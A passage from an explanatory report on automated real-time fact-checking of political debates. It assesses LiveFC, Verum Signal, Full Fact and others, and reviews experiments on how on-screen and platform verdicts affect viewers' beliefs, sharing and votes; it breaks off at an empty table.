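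On the 30 shared claims, LiveFC's macro F1 was 83.9%, with a precision of 82.6% and a recall of 85.8%. A version of F1 that gives more weight to the more common verdict was 87.3%. LiveFC therefore probably agreed with PolitiFact on about 26 of the 30 claims. With so few claims, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. PolitiFact also uses ratings such as "half true", which someone must have converted to one of LiveFC's two labels before making the comparison.

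The larger problem is that the 30 claims are only about 4% of the 691 verdicts and aren't a random sample. PolitiFact picks claims that are important, interesting and possible to settle, and these usually have plenty of published evidence. Accuracy on the other 661 could be higher, because many were simple, or lower, because the search may have found little evidence about them.

LiveFC disputed 375 claims, or 54% of the total, which is a reason to doubt its verdicts on the claims PolitiFact didn't check. The true share of false claims is unknown, but suppose for illustration that it was 30%, or about 207 claims. Even if LiveFC had caught all of them, its other 168 "disputed" labels would have been wrong. A system could therefore do well on PolitiFact's 30 claims and still wrongly dispute many others. Checking a random sample of 100 verdicts by hand would have tested LiveFC's accuracy much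 better than the comparison with PolitiFact did.

#### Could later evidence have helped?

LiveFC's score would be less impressive if the system could read articles published after the debate. V and Setty say they applied LiveFC to the live stream. If it reached its verdicts during the debate, almost no such articles could have existed yet. But the paper gives neither the time of each verdict nor the publication dates of the evidence, so a reader can't confirm this.

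LiveFC's one safeguard is to discard web pages from fact-checking sites, which should keep out PolitiFact's own article about the debate. It wouldn't keep out a newspaper story that repeated PolitiFact's findings, and LiveFC also searches Factiverse's collection of fact-checks, which the company updates in real time. Later pages made the model in Lu and Setiawan's experiment more accurate, so such a leak could have raised LiveFC's accuracy too.

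Older fact-checks are a more likely influence. Both candidates had been repeating some of their lines for months, and PolitiFact had probably checked several of them already. A live system can reasonably use those verdicts, as human teams do. However, if LiveFC found PolitiFact's earlier rating of a claim and PolitiFact then gave the same rating, their agreement shows that the search worked, but it is weak evidence of how LiveFC would judge a claim that nobody had checked.

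V and Setty also had three people with a background in automated fact-checking rate the evidence for 20 of the debate claims. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 3.5 for completeness and 3.6 for usefulness. The raters thus found the evidence decent but often incomplete, which makes it poorly suited to a display that offers only "supported" and "disputed".

Other researchers used a 2024 presidential debate to work on speed. *FlashCheck* (2025) describes a system that searches a trimmed and compressed copy of Wikipedia. It ran 3.4 times faster than a standard method searching the full collection, with no significant loss of accuracy, and needed only ordinary processors. Researchers can also exclude evidence published after a debate by using a copy of Wikipedia made before it, but that copy won't contain a jobs figure released the same week.

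### The Danish pilot

LiveFC's best-known trial with working journalists was with the Danish fact-checking organisation Tjekdet during the European Parliament election of June 2024. V and Setty write that the tool helped Tjekdet's staff catch important claims they would otherwise have missed. Setty works for Factiverse, the company behind the tool, and their paper cites Factiverse's own page for this result.

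Tjekdet's editor-in-chief, Thomas Hedin, supports the account in a testimonial on Factiverse's home page, *Spot emerging narratives before they're news*. He says the software picked up claims that a team of five had missed. He puts the transcript's accuracy at almost 95% and says the fact-checks "sometimes" arrived as the words were spoken. According to the same page, Factiverse supplied a live transcript and a list of checkable claims for a 12-hour debate in the Danish parliament.

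In Autentika's interview *Fact checking in the age of AI no longer just for newsrooms*, Factiverse gives the same 95% for a project in Danish and says that its partner could monitor debates with one or two people instead of six. Both 95% figures measure transcription accuracy, which means that about one word in 20 is wrong. They don't measure how many verdicts were right.

Hedin has no obvious reason to praise a tool that wastes his staff's time, so the claim that it catches things people miss is believable. The claim is also modest, since five tired people can't write down every statement in a long debate, and software that doesn't get tired will find some they missed. But neither Factiverse nor V and Setty report how many claims it caught, how many of its verdicts the journalists rejected, or whether Tjekdet published any verdict without checking it again. The pilot therefore supports using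 the software as a note-taker for fact-checkers, as Hedin describes it, but not relying on it for automatic verdicts.

### How Full Fact covers a debate

On 4 June 2024, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer met in the first televised debate of the British election campaign. Half of Full Fact's editorial team watched together in London while the others followed from home. One person entered each checkable claim in a shared document, with help from an automatic transcript, and the team looked first at claims that software had flagged as repeats.

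Several fact-checkers then added notes and possible verdicts, while at least two editors decided what to publish and reviewed the wording. Full Fact published more than 20 posts over the hour. LiveFC produced verdicts at more than 20 times that rate in the US debate later that month.

The team's speed came mostly from its 22,785-word file of earlier verdicts, which more than a dozen fact-checkers and volunteers kept up to date throughout the campaign. In effect, this is claim matching done by people, who can see when a politician has changed a figure or dropped the word that made an old claim false, and can decide that the old verdict no longer applies.

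Full Fact's team offers a quick verdict on a new claim only if it already knows where to find the data or can get the answer another way. In 2022 Liz Truss told her party's conference that she was the first prime minister to have gone to a comprehensive, a type of non-selective state school. A fact-checker started contacting the old schools of former prime ministers. Theresa May had also attended a comprehensive, and Full Fact confirmed that the school had become one before she left. A program that found May's school in a search could easily have failed to check when it became a comprehensive.

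Full Fact posts its verdicts on social media and in live blogs, so they don't appear over the broadcast. Each verdict states the claim as well as the conclusion, so readers are much less likely to match it to the wrong speaker than they would be with a pop-up. But the verdicts reach only people who are looking at a second screen, and many debate viewers won't be.

The method takes a lot of labour. Full Fact covered nine debates and television events during the 2024 campaign and follows Prime Minister's Questions in most weeks, but it says it can't always find the staff. It publishes no error rate or typical delay for its live posts, so there is no figure to compare with LiveFC's 83.9%. Its process gives two people a chance to stop a bad verdict before the public sees it. Full Fact now licenses its tools for a fee, so other organisations can use the software without the team.

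### Election trials in 2025 and 2026

Stop Fals, a Moldovan fact-checking team, has covered debates both with and without this kind of software. EDMO's *Debate and Disinformation* reports that the team checked candidates' statements in real time in debates on public television during the 2024 presidential election and the referendum on joining the European Union. During the parliamentary election campaign a year later, there were six debates in one week. Factiverse says its software extracted 368 checkable claims from them as the candidates spoke and sorted the claims by theme. Stop Fals then went on television minutes after each debate ended.

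In that second case, software found the claims and people presented the results. These broadcasts aired after the debates, so they were not quite live fact-checking, but they avoided several of Squash's problems. The fact-checkers could choose the claims that mattered, say who had made each one and explain the verdict in full sentences. The drawback was a delay of up to the length of the debate, and viewers who switched off at the end would have missed the corrections.

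Before Norway's election in September 2025, Factiverse was also helping the public broadcaster NRK analyse video and other material in real time, according to Resilience Media's *From Stateless Teen to Tech Founder*. In the Czech Republic, its software identified about a thousand checkable public statements around that year's parliamentary election, its chief executive, Maria Amelie, said in National Press Club's *Norwegian Startup Helps Media Outlets Identify Disinformation* (2026). These accounts all come from the company or from interviews with it, and they count the claims found but give no figure for correct verdicts.

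#### The US midterms

The largest set of live verdicts so far comes from the American midterm campaign of autumn 2026. Verum Signal, a commercial service, covered 25 debates in 12 states between 30 September and 28 October, most of them as they aired and a few from recordings. Its own report, *The 2026 debates, claim by claim* (2026), counts 1,212 rated claims and 3,847 cited sources, or about three per claim. The service had only part of the broadcast for three debates, and it rated just four claims in one of those.

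Excluding those three, Verum Signal rated about 54 claims per debate. It says it extracted every checkable claim, yet LiveFC found 691 in a single evening. Differences in debate length and style are unlikely to explain a 13-fold gap, so the two systems must use very different criteria for what is worth checking. At 54 claims per debate, a viewer gets perhaps one verdict every minute or two, which is slow enough to read.

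The service also shows that automation can cover debates Squash couldn't. Most of the debates it covered were for governor or senator, and one was for Arizona's secretary of state, an office whose candidates seldom attract national fact-checkers. On 8 October alone, it covered four debates in three states and rated 226 claims. PolitiFact also followed four debates that night, but *Media Monitor* mentions real-time checking for only one of them, the Senate debate in Maine.

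That debate would make a good test because Verum Signal rated 63 claims from the same broadcast. Comparing its verdicts with PolitiFact's would show which claims both checked and how often they disagreed. A third party could then check a sample of the claims that PolitiFact did not cover.

Verum Signal is more open about its corrections than most companies. After each debate it rechecks speakers' names and reviews flagged ratings, and it adds a public note when it changes a rating. Over the season it changed 43 ratings, or 3.5% of the total. Correction notes appear on 48 claims, so at least a few of the notes probably concern something other than the rating, such as the speaker's name.

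The 3.5% figure does not measure the error rate, because the company reviews flagged ratings and wrong verdicts that nobody questioned remain on the site. The real rate is at least the share of ratings that reviewers were right to change, and it could be several times higher. Corrections made after the debate also come too late for people who followed it live, unless they go back and look.

In November 2026 Verum Signal moved on to press conferences, where it says a verdict usually takes less than a minute. According to its *Live press conferences, claim by claim*, the service checks only what officials say and shows reporters' questions for context. This protects journalists from having ratings attached to their names, but a false statement in a question goes unmarked, even if the official's answer depends on it. The verdicts include "overstated" and "not verifiable", so unlike LiveFC the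 service can decline to take a side.

#### ClaimCrush

Some products have reached the public with no reported trial. In May 2026, ClaimCrush announced a feature that checks claims during broadcasts on YouTube and Instagram and in group calls on Discord. In a press release carried by TechIntelPro, *ClaimCrush Launches Real-Time Fact-Checking for Video and Live Streams* (2026), the company promises "instant verification" through a website, an Android app and a browser extension. The release includes no accuracy figure, measured delay or account of a test at a real event.

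The release lists three verdicts: supported, partially supported and contradicted. If those are the only ones, the software has no label for a claim that its sources don't cover. Organisations that pay for a custom version can choose which sources count as reliable, so two customers could get different verdicts on the same sentence.

ClaimCrush also has a debate mode, in which an AI checks the participants' claims, assesses their logic and names a winner. Verum Signal refuses to name a winner or score candidates. If the software wrongly marks one true claim as contradicted in a close debate, the error could change who wins, whereas a viewer given a list of separate verdicts can open the source and discount the wrong one.

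## What viewers do with a verdict shown during the event

Suppose Mayor Cole says that burglaries in Eastmere fell by 20%, and "contradicted" appears under the picture five seconds later. A viewer might stop believing the figure. She might also think less of Cole, decide to vote for Reyes, or spend so long reading the evidence that she misses Reyes's reply. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a Cole supporter can accept that burglaries didn't fall and still vote for him because of the bus fares.

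Researchers have often measured how fact-checks affect belief, opinion of the speaker and voting intention, but rarely with verdicts shown on video. Hardly anyone has measured how much of the event viewers miss while reading a verdict.

### Beliefs, ratings and votes

The experiment most like a live display used a recorded debate. *Real-time fact-checking can change people's opinion about a candidate* (Wintersieck, 2017) describes showing 321 people an edited 2013 debate between the candidates for governor of New Jersey, Republican Chris Christie and Democrat Barbara Buono. In nine versions, a banner at the bottom of the screen showed a fact-check attributed to PolitiFact, Fox or MSNBC. The fact-check confirmed a candidate's statement, contradicted it or gave a mixed verdict.

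When the banner confirmed a candidate's statements, viewers rated that candidate's performance higher and were more likely to say the candidate had won. When it contradicted the statements, both measures fell. A "half true" rating had the same effect as no fact-check, and the source of the fact-check made no detectable difference.

Voting intentions also changed. After a banner confirmed Buono's honesty, independents were 54% more likely to say they would vote for her, strong Democrats were 47% more likely, and strong Republicans 16%. When the banner rated Christie's statements mostly false, independents and strong Democrats were each 40% less likely to choose him, and strong Republicans 12%.

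These are very large effects for one banner, and the groups were small. With at least ten versions of the video, the average group had no more than 32 people, and fewer once Wintersieck divided them by party. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, and a modest effect of "half true" could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, only the banner differed between versions, so viewers were responding to the verdict. A wrong verdict would presumably have had the same effect.

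Two experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign found much less effect on votes. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues tested fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims on larger samples. In the first, 1,203 people from a polling firm's panel and 2,983 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a short article on what Trump had said about crime in his convention speech. For some of them, the article also included official figures showing that violent crime had fallen for decades.

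Everyone then rated how crime had changed on a five-point scale, where higher numbers meant a larger increase. Among Trump's supporters in the polling panel, the average was 4.17 without the fact-check and 3.31 with it. When the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures, the average was 3.62, so his denial seems to have undone about a third of the fact-check's effect. In a debate, a candidate can issue a similar denial within seconds.

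The fact-check had no significant effect on what these supporters thought of Trump. But they rated the article as less accurate and less fair when it included the fact-check, even though their beliefs had moved towards it. A broadcaster could likewise correct some viewers' beliefs while losing their trust.

In the second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to watch Trump's first debate with Hillary Clinton and surveyed them as soon as it ended. All of them read Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A random half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. In an analysis of 825 people, this fact-check lowered the average answer to whether unemployment had risen by 0.54 points on a five-point scale among Trump's supporters and by 0.34 among Clinton's.

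Five days later, 527 people answered questions about the candidates. The table shows the estimates for Trump's supporters, on scales that appear to run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | No fact-check | Fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Trump won the debate | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Favourable view of Trump | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Intention to vote for Trump | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant. The margin of error for the vote was about six points either way, so the result rules out shifts as large as those in the New Jersey experiment but not a shift of two or three points, which could decide a close election.

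*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) later confirmed the main pattern with far more people, in eight experiments with 17,681 participants during the last two months of the 2020 US campaign. Participants saw false claims that were circulating at the time, some with PolitiFact's fact-check and some without. On a 100-point scale, the fact-checks lowered belief in the claims by an average of 10.5 points, which more than cancelled the 4.3 points that the false claims had added. Feelings towards the politicians and groups involved changed by less than a quarter of a point out of 100. About 66% of the effect on belief remained after a week, and 50% after more than two weeks.

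Fact-checks fairly reliably change what people believe about a claim, and they can change who people think won a debate. The evidence on votes is less consistent. One possible reason is that nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump, while many of the university students in Wintersieck's study may have known little about Buono. If that is right, live verdicts would affect votes most in local races like Eastmere's. A mistaken flag would also do the most damage there, because viewers would have little else to judge the candidate by.

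### When the verdict arrives

Developers of live systems usually assume that a correction works better the sooner it comes. Garrett and Weeks, in *The Promise and Peril of Real-Time Corrections to Political Misperceptions*, tested this assumption in 2011 on 574 Americans, using written text. Participants read an accurate article about electronic health records, then an invented blog post claiming, among other things, that employers and government officials could open anyone's records.

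One group saw the false statements in red, with a correction attributed to FactCheck.org underneath. A second group read the plain post, spent three minutes spotting differences between pictures, and then read the same correction. A third group saw no correction until the study was over. Participants answered seven questions about who could see the records, with total scores ranging from 7 to 49 points. Compared with no correction, the delayed correction raised scores by 3.3 points and the immediate one by 5.2.

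That average conceals a large difference between people who liked the idea of electronic records and people who didn't. Applying the paper's regression to different starting opinions, from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), gives these gains in accuracy:

| Opinion beforehand | Immediate correction | Delayed correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | +3.4 |
| 4 | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| 7 | +7.6 | +3.6 |

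People who disliked electronic records were the most inclined to believe the false post. For them, an immediate correction worked statistically no better than no correction, while a delayed one worked about as well as it did for everyone else. These readers found the correction less credible when it appeared right beside the claim. Garrett and Weeks had suspected that an immediate correction would provoke people into arguing back, but they found no sign of this.

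This is discouraging for political debates, because the viewers most likely to believe a candidate's false claim are usually that candidate's supporters. But the study covered only one issue, and its immediate correction marked false sentences before people had read them, while a live verdict appears after viewers have heard the claim.

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021), 2,683 participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some while reading it, and some immediately after rating it. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines without tags. Tags shown after the rating had reduced mistakes by 25.3%, and tags shown during reading by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand had no consistent effect.

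A verdict shown a few seconds after a sentence is much closer to the "after" condition, so this result favours live checking more than the health records study does. Brashier and colleagues think that a tag works as feedback once people have made up their minds, and that the surprise of being wrong helps them remember the tag. But their participants had to rate each headline before the tag appeared. Someone half-listening to a debate may not form an opinion of a claim before the verdict arrives, and would then benefit less.

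Most of the advantage also came from the true headlines. For false headlines alone, the difference between showing tags during and after reading was small enough to be due to chance. A display that flags only false claims might therefore gain little from the better timing.

Another experiment found no such advantage for late warnings. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) tested 12 true headlines and three invented ones, with a warning before, during or after each invented one. The warnings helped at first, and those shown beforehand did slightly better on some measures. Two weeks later, participants in all three groups again believed stories they had once known were false, especially stories that suited their politics. This study is weaker evidence on timing than the one by Brashier and colleagues, because it used only three false headlines and only 418 people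 completed both surveys, but it does show how easily people forget a brief warning.

None of these studies compared a verdict shown three seconds after a claim with one shown after 30 seconds or at the end of a debate. They therefore give no reason to prefer a two-second verdict to a more accurate one that takes 20 seconds, as long as viewers can still tell which claim it refers to.

The better argument for speed is that more people will see the verdict. Just under 48 million people watched the June 2024 Biden–Trump debate on television. CNN's fact-checker went on air more than an hour after it ended, shortly before midnight on the East Coast, according to ABC News' *Fact checks were prevalent during and after the Biden-Trump debate*. Some journalists published checks online during the debate, but viewers had to look for them on a second screen. NPR and CNN had planned similar online coverage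 for the 2020 debates, according to Axios' *Media prepares to fact check debates in real time* (2020). If, for example, an on-screen verdict reaches 80% of viewers and a late report reaches 20%, the report would need four times the effect on each person to have the same total effect.

### What a moving broadcast adds

People reading headlines can stop and think, but viewers of a live debate have to read verdicts while it continues. If each verdict takes five seconds to read, reading them all would take up more than 60% of the debate at LiveFC's rate of about one every eight seconds, and 5% at Verum Signal's average of 54 in 90 minutes. The number of verdicts may therefore affect viewers' attention more than how quickly each one appears.

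Corrections also take effort to absorb. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* tracked people's eye movements as they read stories that later withdrew a false explanation, and found that the withdrawal took extra processing. When the correction repeated the false explanation, people read faster overall and were less influenced by it afterwards. A banner reading "Burglaries fell 20%: contradicted" should therefore work better than "Contradicted" alone. It would also help viewers tell which sentence or speaker is being judged, which was a problem with Squash's pop-ups. The participants were mostly young female students reading text, though, so the benefit may be smaller for people listening to speech.

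Many viewers don't give the debate their full attention. Guess, of the Squash team, pointed out that people watch debates while cooking, using their phones or looking after children. Divided attention weakens memory, and according to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* it may particularly impair the processing of corrections. In the worst case, a distracted viewer would remember the false claim because the correction repeated it, but forget that it was false. One of the paper's experiments found that corrections could backfire in this way, but the next clearly did not.

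Time pressure also makes people worse at judging claims for themselves. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, participants rated the accuracy of news headlines on a five-point scale, three times a day for two weeks. They rated true headlines about 1.1 points higher than false ones when they had no time limit, but only about 0.8 points higher when they had one. Viewers who have to judge quickly may be less able to notice when an on-screen verdict is wrong.

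Duke's first tests with viewers, in 2018, showed some of these difficulties. *Beyond the Red Couch* (Adair, 2019) describes how 16 people watched State of the Union speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump with on-screen fact-checks. They loved the idea, but the display often confused them. Some didn't understand ratings such as "true" and "false", and others assumed that any statement without a fact-check must be true. That assumption would badly mislead viewers using Squash, which showed no fact-check for most claims.

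The 16 viewers also seemed to dislike ratings. This surprised Mahone, who designed Duke's later tests, because most research suggested that people prefer them. Mahone reported in 2020 that participants in a 1,500-person follow-up experiment did want ratings on the screen. That preference doesn't show that viewers understand the ratings or remember them the next day. One person in Duke's later surveys wanted to be able to turn the display off because "none of the fact-checkers are credible".

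A test on real television could have answered more of these questions. Adair told the Associated Press in June 2024 that Duke had run one experiment with on-screen fact-checks at a North Carolina station in 2020, according to ABC News. The story gives no results, and Adair doesn't mention the experiment in his list of lessons from Squash. He may have meant PolitiFact's stream of the first 2020 presidential debate with the Raleigh station WRAL. PolitiFact's announcement of the stream, *Video livestream, live fact-checking of first 2020 presidential debate* (2020), doesn't mention Duke. Duke does not appear to have published findings on what viewers of its experiment understood, believed or missed.

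### AI verdicts and video

Very few experiments, even from 2025 and 2026, have tested AI verdicts shown with video. V and Setty didn't test LiveFC's effect on an audience. The nearest recent experiment is *Feeling-the-Facts*, the smartwatch study, in which 34 people watched scripted videos while the researchers simulated the watch's alerts. Compared with no help, the alerts made people better at telling true claims from false ones as they heard them, and more likely to look for evidence.

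The researchers also tested the effects of the watch's mistakes. When it flagged a true claim as false, people became significantly more sceptical of accurate information, according to MIT Media Lab. When it missed a false claim, the effect was much smaller, because people mostly relied on their own judgement. The alerts didn't add to participants' mental burden, which is encouraging for the problem of attention. But a buzz on the wrist takes less attention than a paragraph under a video, and people in a laboratory have few distractions.

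People may rely even more on AI when they haven't heard the original statement. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) gave participants an AI assistant while they answered questions about videos. The assistant helped a great deal when people hadn't watched the relevant part. But when the researchers secretly replaced it with one that gave wrong answers in the last round for one group, accuracy among people who had skipped the relevant part fell to around 20%. Having an assistant made almost no difference to participants' confidence. The assistant answered questions rather than judging claims, but a viewer who missed a statement and sees "contradicted" on the screen is in a similar position.

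AI verdicts may also affect beliefs differently from the human fact-checks in the election experiments. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested fact-checks written by a language model that correctly identified 90% of false headlines. These fact-checks did not significantly improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human-written ones did. Newer models may explain their verdicts better, but the result shows that a fairly accurate checker doesn't automatically make its audience more accurate.

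The smartwatch results suggest that a system should stay silent when it is unsure. Silence could be riskier on a public screen, where viewers may take it to mean that the statement is true, as some of Duke's viewers did. A "not covered" label would prevent that, but it would also give viewers one more thing to read while the candidates are talking.

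## What studies of labels on online platforms add

Researchers have studied verdicts on online posts much more than verdicts on claims made in debates, such as Mayor Cole's claim about burglaries. Platforms have attached verdicts to posts for years, and researchers can count the reposts, likes and deletions that follow. These studies are the largest body of evidence on verdicts attached to speech at scale, although almost all of them concern text, pictures and recorded video.

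### Who labels posts, and how fast

Online platforms use three kinds of checker to label posts. On Facebook and Instagram, professional fact-checkers rate posts and Meta attaches a warning label. Their checks usually take days. Since April 2025, Meta has used these fact-checkers only outside the United States, according to *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025).

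On X, users write the labels, which the platform calls Community Notes. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduces the form that contributors fill in. They can flag factual errors, altered pictures, outdated information, missing context, unverified claims and jokes that people might take literally, so a note can correct a post that contains no false statements.

Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X doesn't simply average these ratings, because a large group with the same politics could then push through any note it liked. Its software fits a model that predicts the rating rater *u* gives note *n*:

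$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is how far the note appeals to one side. The note's helpfulness score is *i*ₙ, and X shows the note if this score is high enough.

Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. Everyone on the left finds the first note helpful and nobody on the right does, so its simple average is 0.8. The second note averages 0.7 on both sides. Leaving out *μ* and *i*ᵤ, the first note's ratings in the model are 0.5 plus or minus 0.5, depending on the rater's side, and the second's are 0.7 with no lean, so the second note ranks higher despite its lower simple average.

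This process is slow, and most notes never pass it. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that notes have typically appeared after a post has received about 80% of its engagement. X never shows a note on 91% of the posts for which someone proposes one.

The fastest labels come from chatbots. X users can reply to a post with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's chatbot, answers publicly. *Fact-check?* examined 29,294 posts that people questioned this way in January and February 2026. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. X showed a note on 3.3% of the same posts, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

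| Label | Who decides | Usual speed | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional warning | Fact-checkers | Days | Anyone who sees the post |
| Community Note | Raters who usually disagree | Hours | Anyone who sees the post |
| Grok's answer | A language model | About a minute | The person asking and people reading the replies |

### Belief, sharing and posts without labels

The best evidence on labels from professional fact-checkers comes from *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024), which combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants. Participants judged true and false posts, with either no labels or warnings on most of the false ones.

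According to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), the warnings reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. These are relative changes, so if 40% of people would believe a post without a warning, about 29% would believe it with one, on average.

Meta's figures suggest that labels also affect real sharing. Maldita.es reports that at least 53% of European users who were about to share a labelled post on Facebook or Instagram decided not to when they saw the warning. But this figure has no comparison group, and some people would probably have stopped at any extra screen, even one without a warning.

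Labels seem to work better with an explanation. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people trusted explanatory notes more than bare flags such as "Checked by fact-checkers", whatever their politics. A live banner with only the word "contradicted" is closer to a bare flag than to a note.

Readers may accept a correction even from a fact-checker they know to be partisan. Lee and colleagues showed 216 Americans six real and six false political headlines. One group read that a "Blue Fact-Checker" leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false, then saw its warnings on the false headlines. Another group saw the same warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite lean, and a third saw no warnings.

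On a seven-point accuracy scale, participants rated false headlines 3.31 on average without warnings, 2.34 with warnings from a fact-checker on their own political side and 2.31 with warnings from one on the other side. Warnings also lowered ratings of false headlines that suited participants' politics, from 4.24 to 2.64 when the fact-checker shared their politics and to 2.81 when it didn't. Conservatives were especially ready to reject a pro-liberal falsehood when the liberal fact-checker had flagged it, perhaps because the checker was criticising its own side.

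This is encouraging for a live checker that half the audience considers biased, but the test conditions were favorable. Every warning was correct, and Lee and colleagues used only falsehoods that real fact-checkers on both sides had debunked. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a partisan checker makes mistakes or ignores one side's false claims.

#### The implied truth effect

Labels on some posts can also change how people see the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines makes people see the unlabelled false ones as more accurate. Readers seem to assume that someone has checked the unlabelled headlines and found nothing wrong. The two experiments had 6,739 participants, according to MIT News, and the effect disappeared when true stories carried a "Verified" tag.

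A checker that labels only some falsehoods can therefore make people more likely to believe the rest. Suppose a platform has 100 false posts and labels 20 of them, which lowers belief in each by 10 percentage points. If belief in each of the other 80 rises by 2.5 points, total belief in the false posts stays the same. In practice, the rise for each unlabeled post may be much smaller, but it applies to many more posts when coverage is low.

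Warnings can also have the opposite side effect of making people more sceptical of everything. *Fact-check?* cites survey experiments in which fact-checks reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people think the checker has looked at every post.

"Verified" tags could help with both problems, but platforms hardly use them. Contributors on X can write a note saying that a post is accurate, but X never displays these notes. They wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in *Fact-check?*. Professional fact-checkers also concentrate on falsehoods. In a collection of about 118,000 fact-checks from 39 organisations, only 8% of the verdicts were "true". Yet Grok rated as true 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a definite answer, so people often doubt accurate posts too.

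### How far notes slow a post down

To measure a note's effect on a post, researchers need to estimate how the post would have spread without it. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 on which someone had proposed a note. X eventually showed a note on 6,757 of them.

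For each of these posts, the researchers built a comparison from posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They weighted the comparison posts so that their combined views, replies, likes and reposts matched the noted post's history until its note appeared. Any later gap between the noted post and the comparison should be the effect of the note. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour.

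After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes and 21.9% fewer replies than it would have without one, but only 13.5% fewer views. Most of the people who would have seen the post therefore still saw it, with a note attached, and many decided not to pass it on.

Over the whole life of a post, the effects were much smaller, with 11.6% fewer reposts and 5.5% fewer views, because the notes came late. If a note cuts a post's remaining reposts by 46.1% but its total by only 11.6%, roughly three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. The same calculation gives the last column of this table, which divides the noted posts into four equal groups by speed.

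| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | About 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | About 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | About 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | About 2% |

Even in the fastest group, about half the reposts came before the note. In the slowest group, views and replies grew faster after the note than they would have without it, so a very late note may draw attention to a post that people had stopped reading. The groups could differ in other ways, though, so speed may not explain the whole pattern.

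Other studies found effects in the same direction. In X's own randomised test, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. The test measured individual decisions, which can add up because a post that someone doesn't repost is also less likely to reach their followers.

Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Chuai and colleagues showing that a note raises the odds of deletion by 103%. Odds are the ratio of deleted posts to posts left up, so if 10% of authors would have deleted a post anyway, doubling the odds would raise that to about 18%, and most would still leave it up.

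Deleting a post doesn't necessarily make its author more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* compared accounts that received a visible note with similar accounts whose proposed notes never appeared, and found no clear difference in how often they later posted misleading content. Notes can also make a conversation more hostile by leading people to write more angry and disgusted replies to the original post, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025).

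### When a language model gives the verdict

The warnings and notes in these studies all depended on human judgement. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested fact-checks from a language model in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw no fact-checks, one saw human fact-checks, one saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, and one could click to see ChatGPT's fact-checks.

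Some participants said whether they believed each headline. Discernment is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 percentage points. ChatGPT's answers lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them, although that drop could be due to chance.

This result came mainly from ChatGPT's labels on the true headlines. It labelled only three of the 20 as true, four as false and the other 13 as unsure. Belief in the four labelled false fell by 12.75 points. ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines correctly, but belief in the two it labelled unsure rose by 9.12 points.

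These six headlines account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop. The four wrong verdicts covered a fifth of the true headlines, so they lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. The two unsure verdicts covered a tenth of the false headlines and raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. The finding about unsure verdicts is the weaker of the two because it depends on only two headlines.

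#### Newer models

He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* that a more accurate model with web search, GPT-5.1, produces better results. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers made one version of the chatbot left-leaning and the other right-leaning, partly by limiting which news sites each could search. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

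The chatbots labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version and the type of headline. The table shows the average change in trust after each verdict.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
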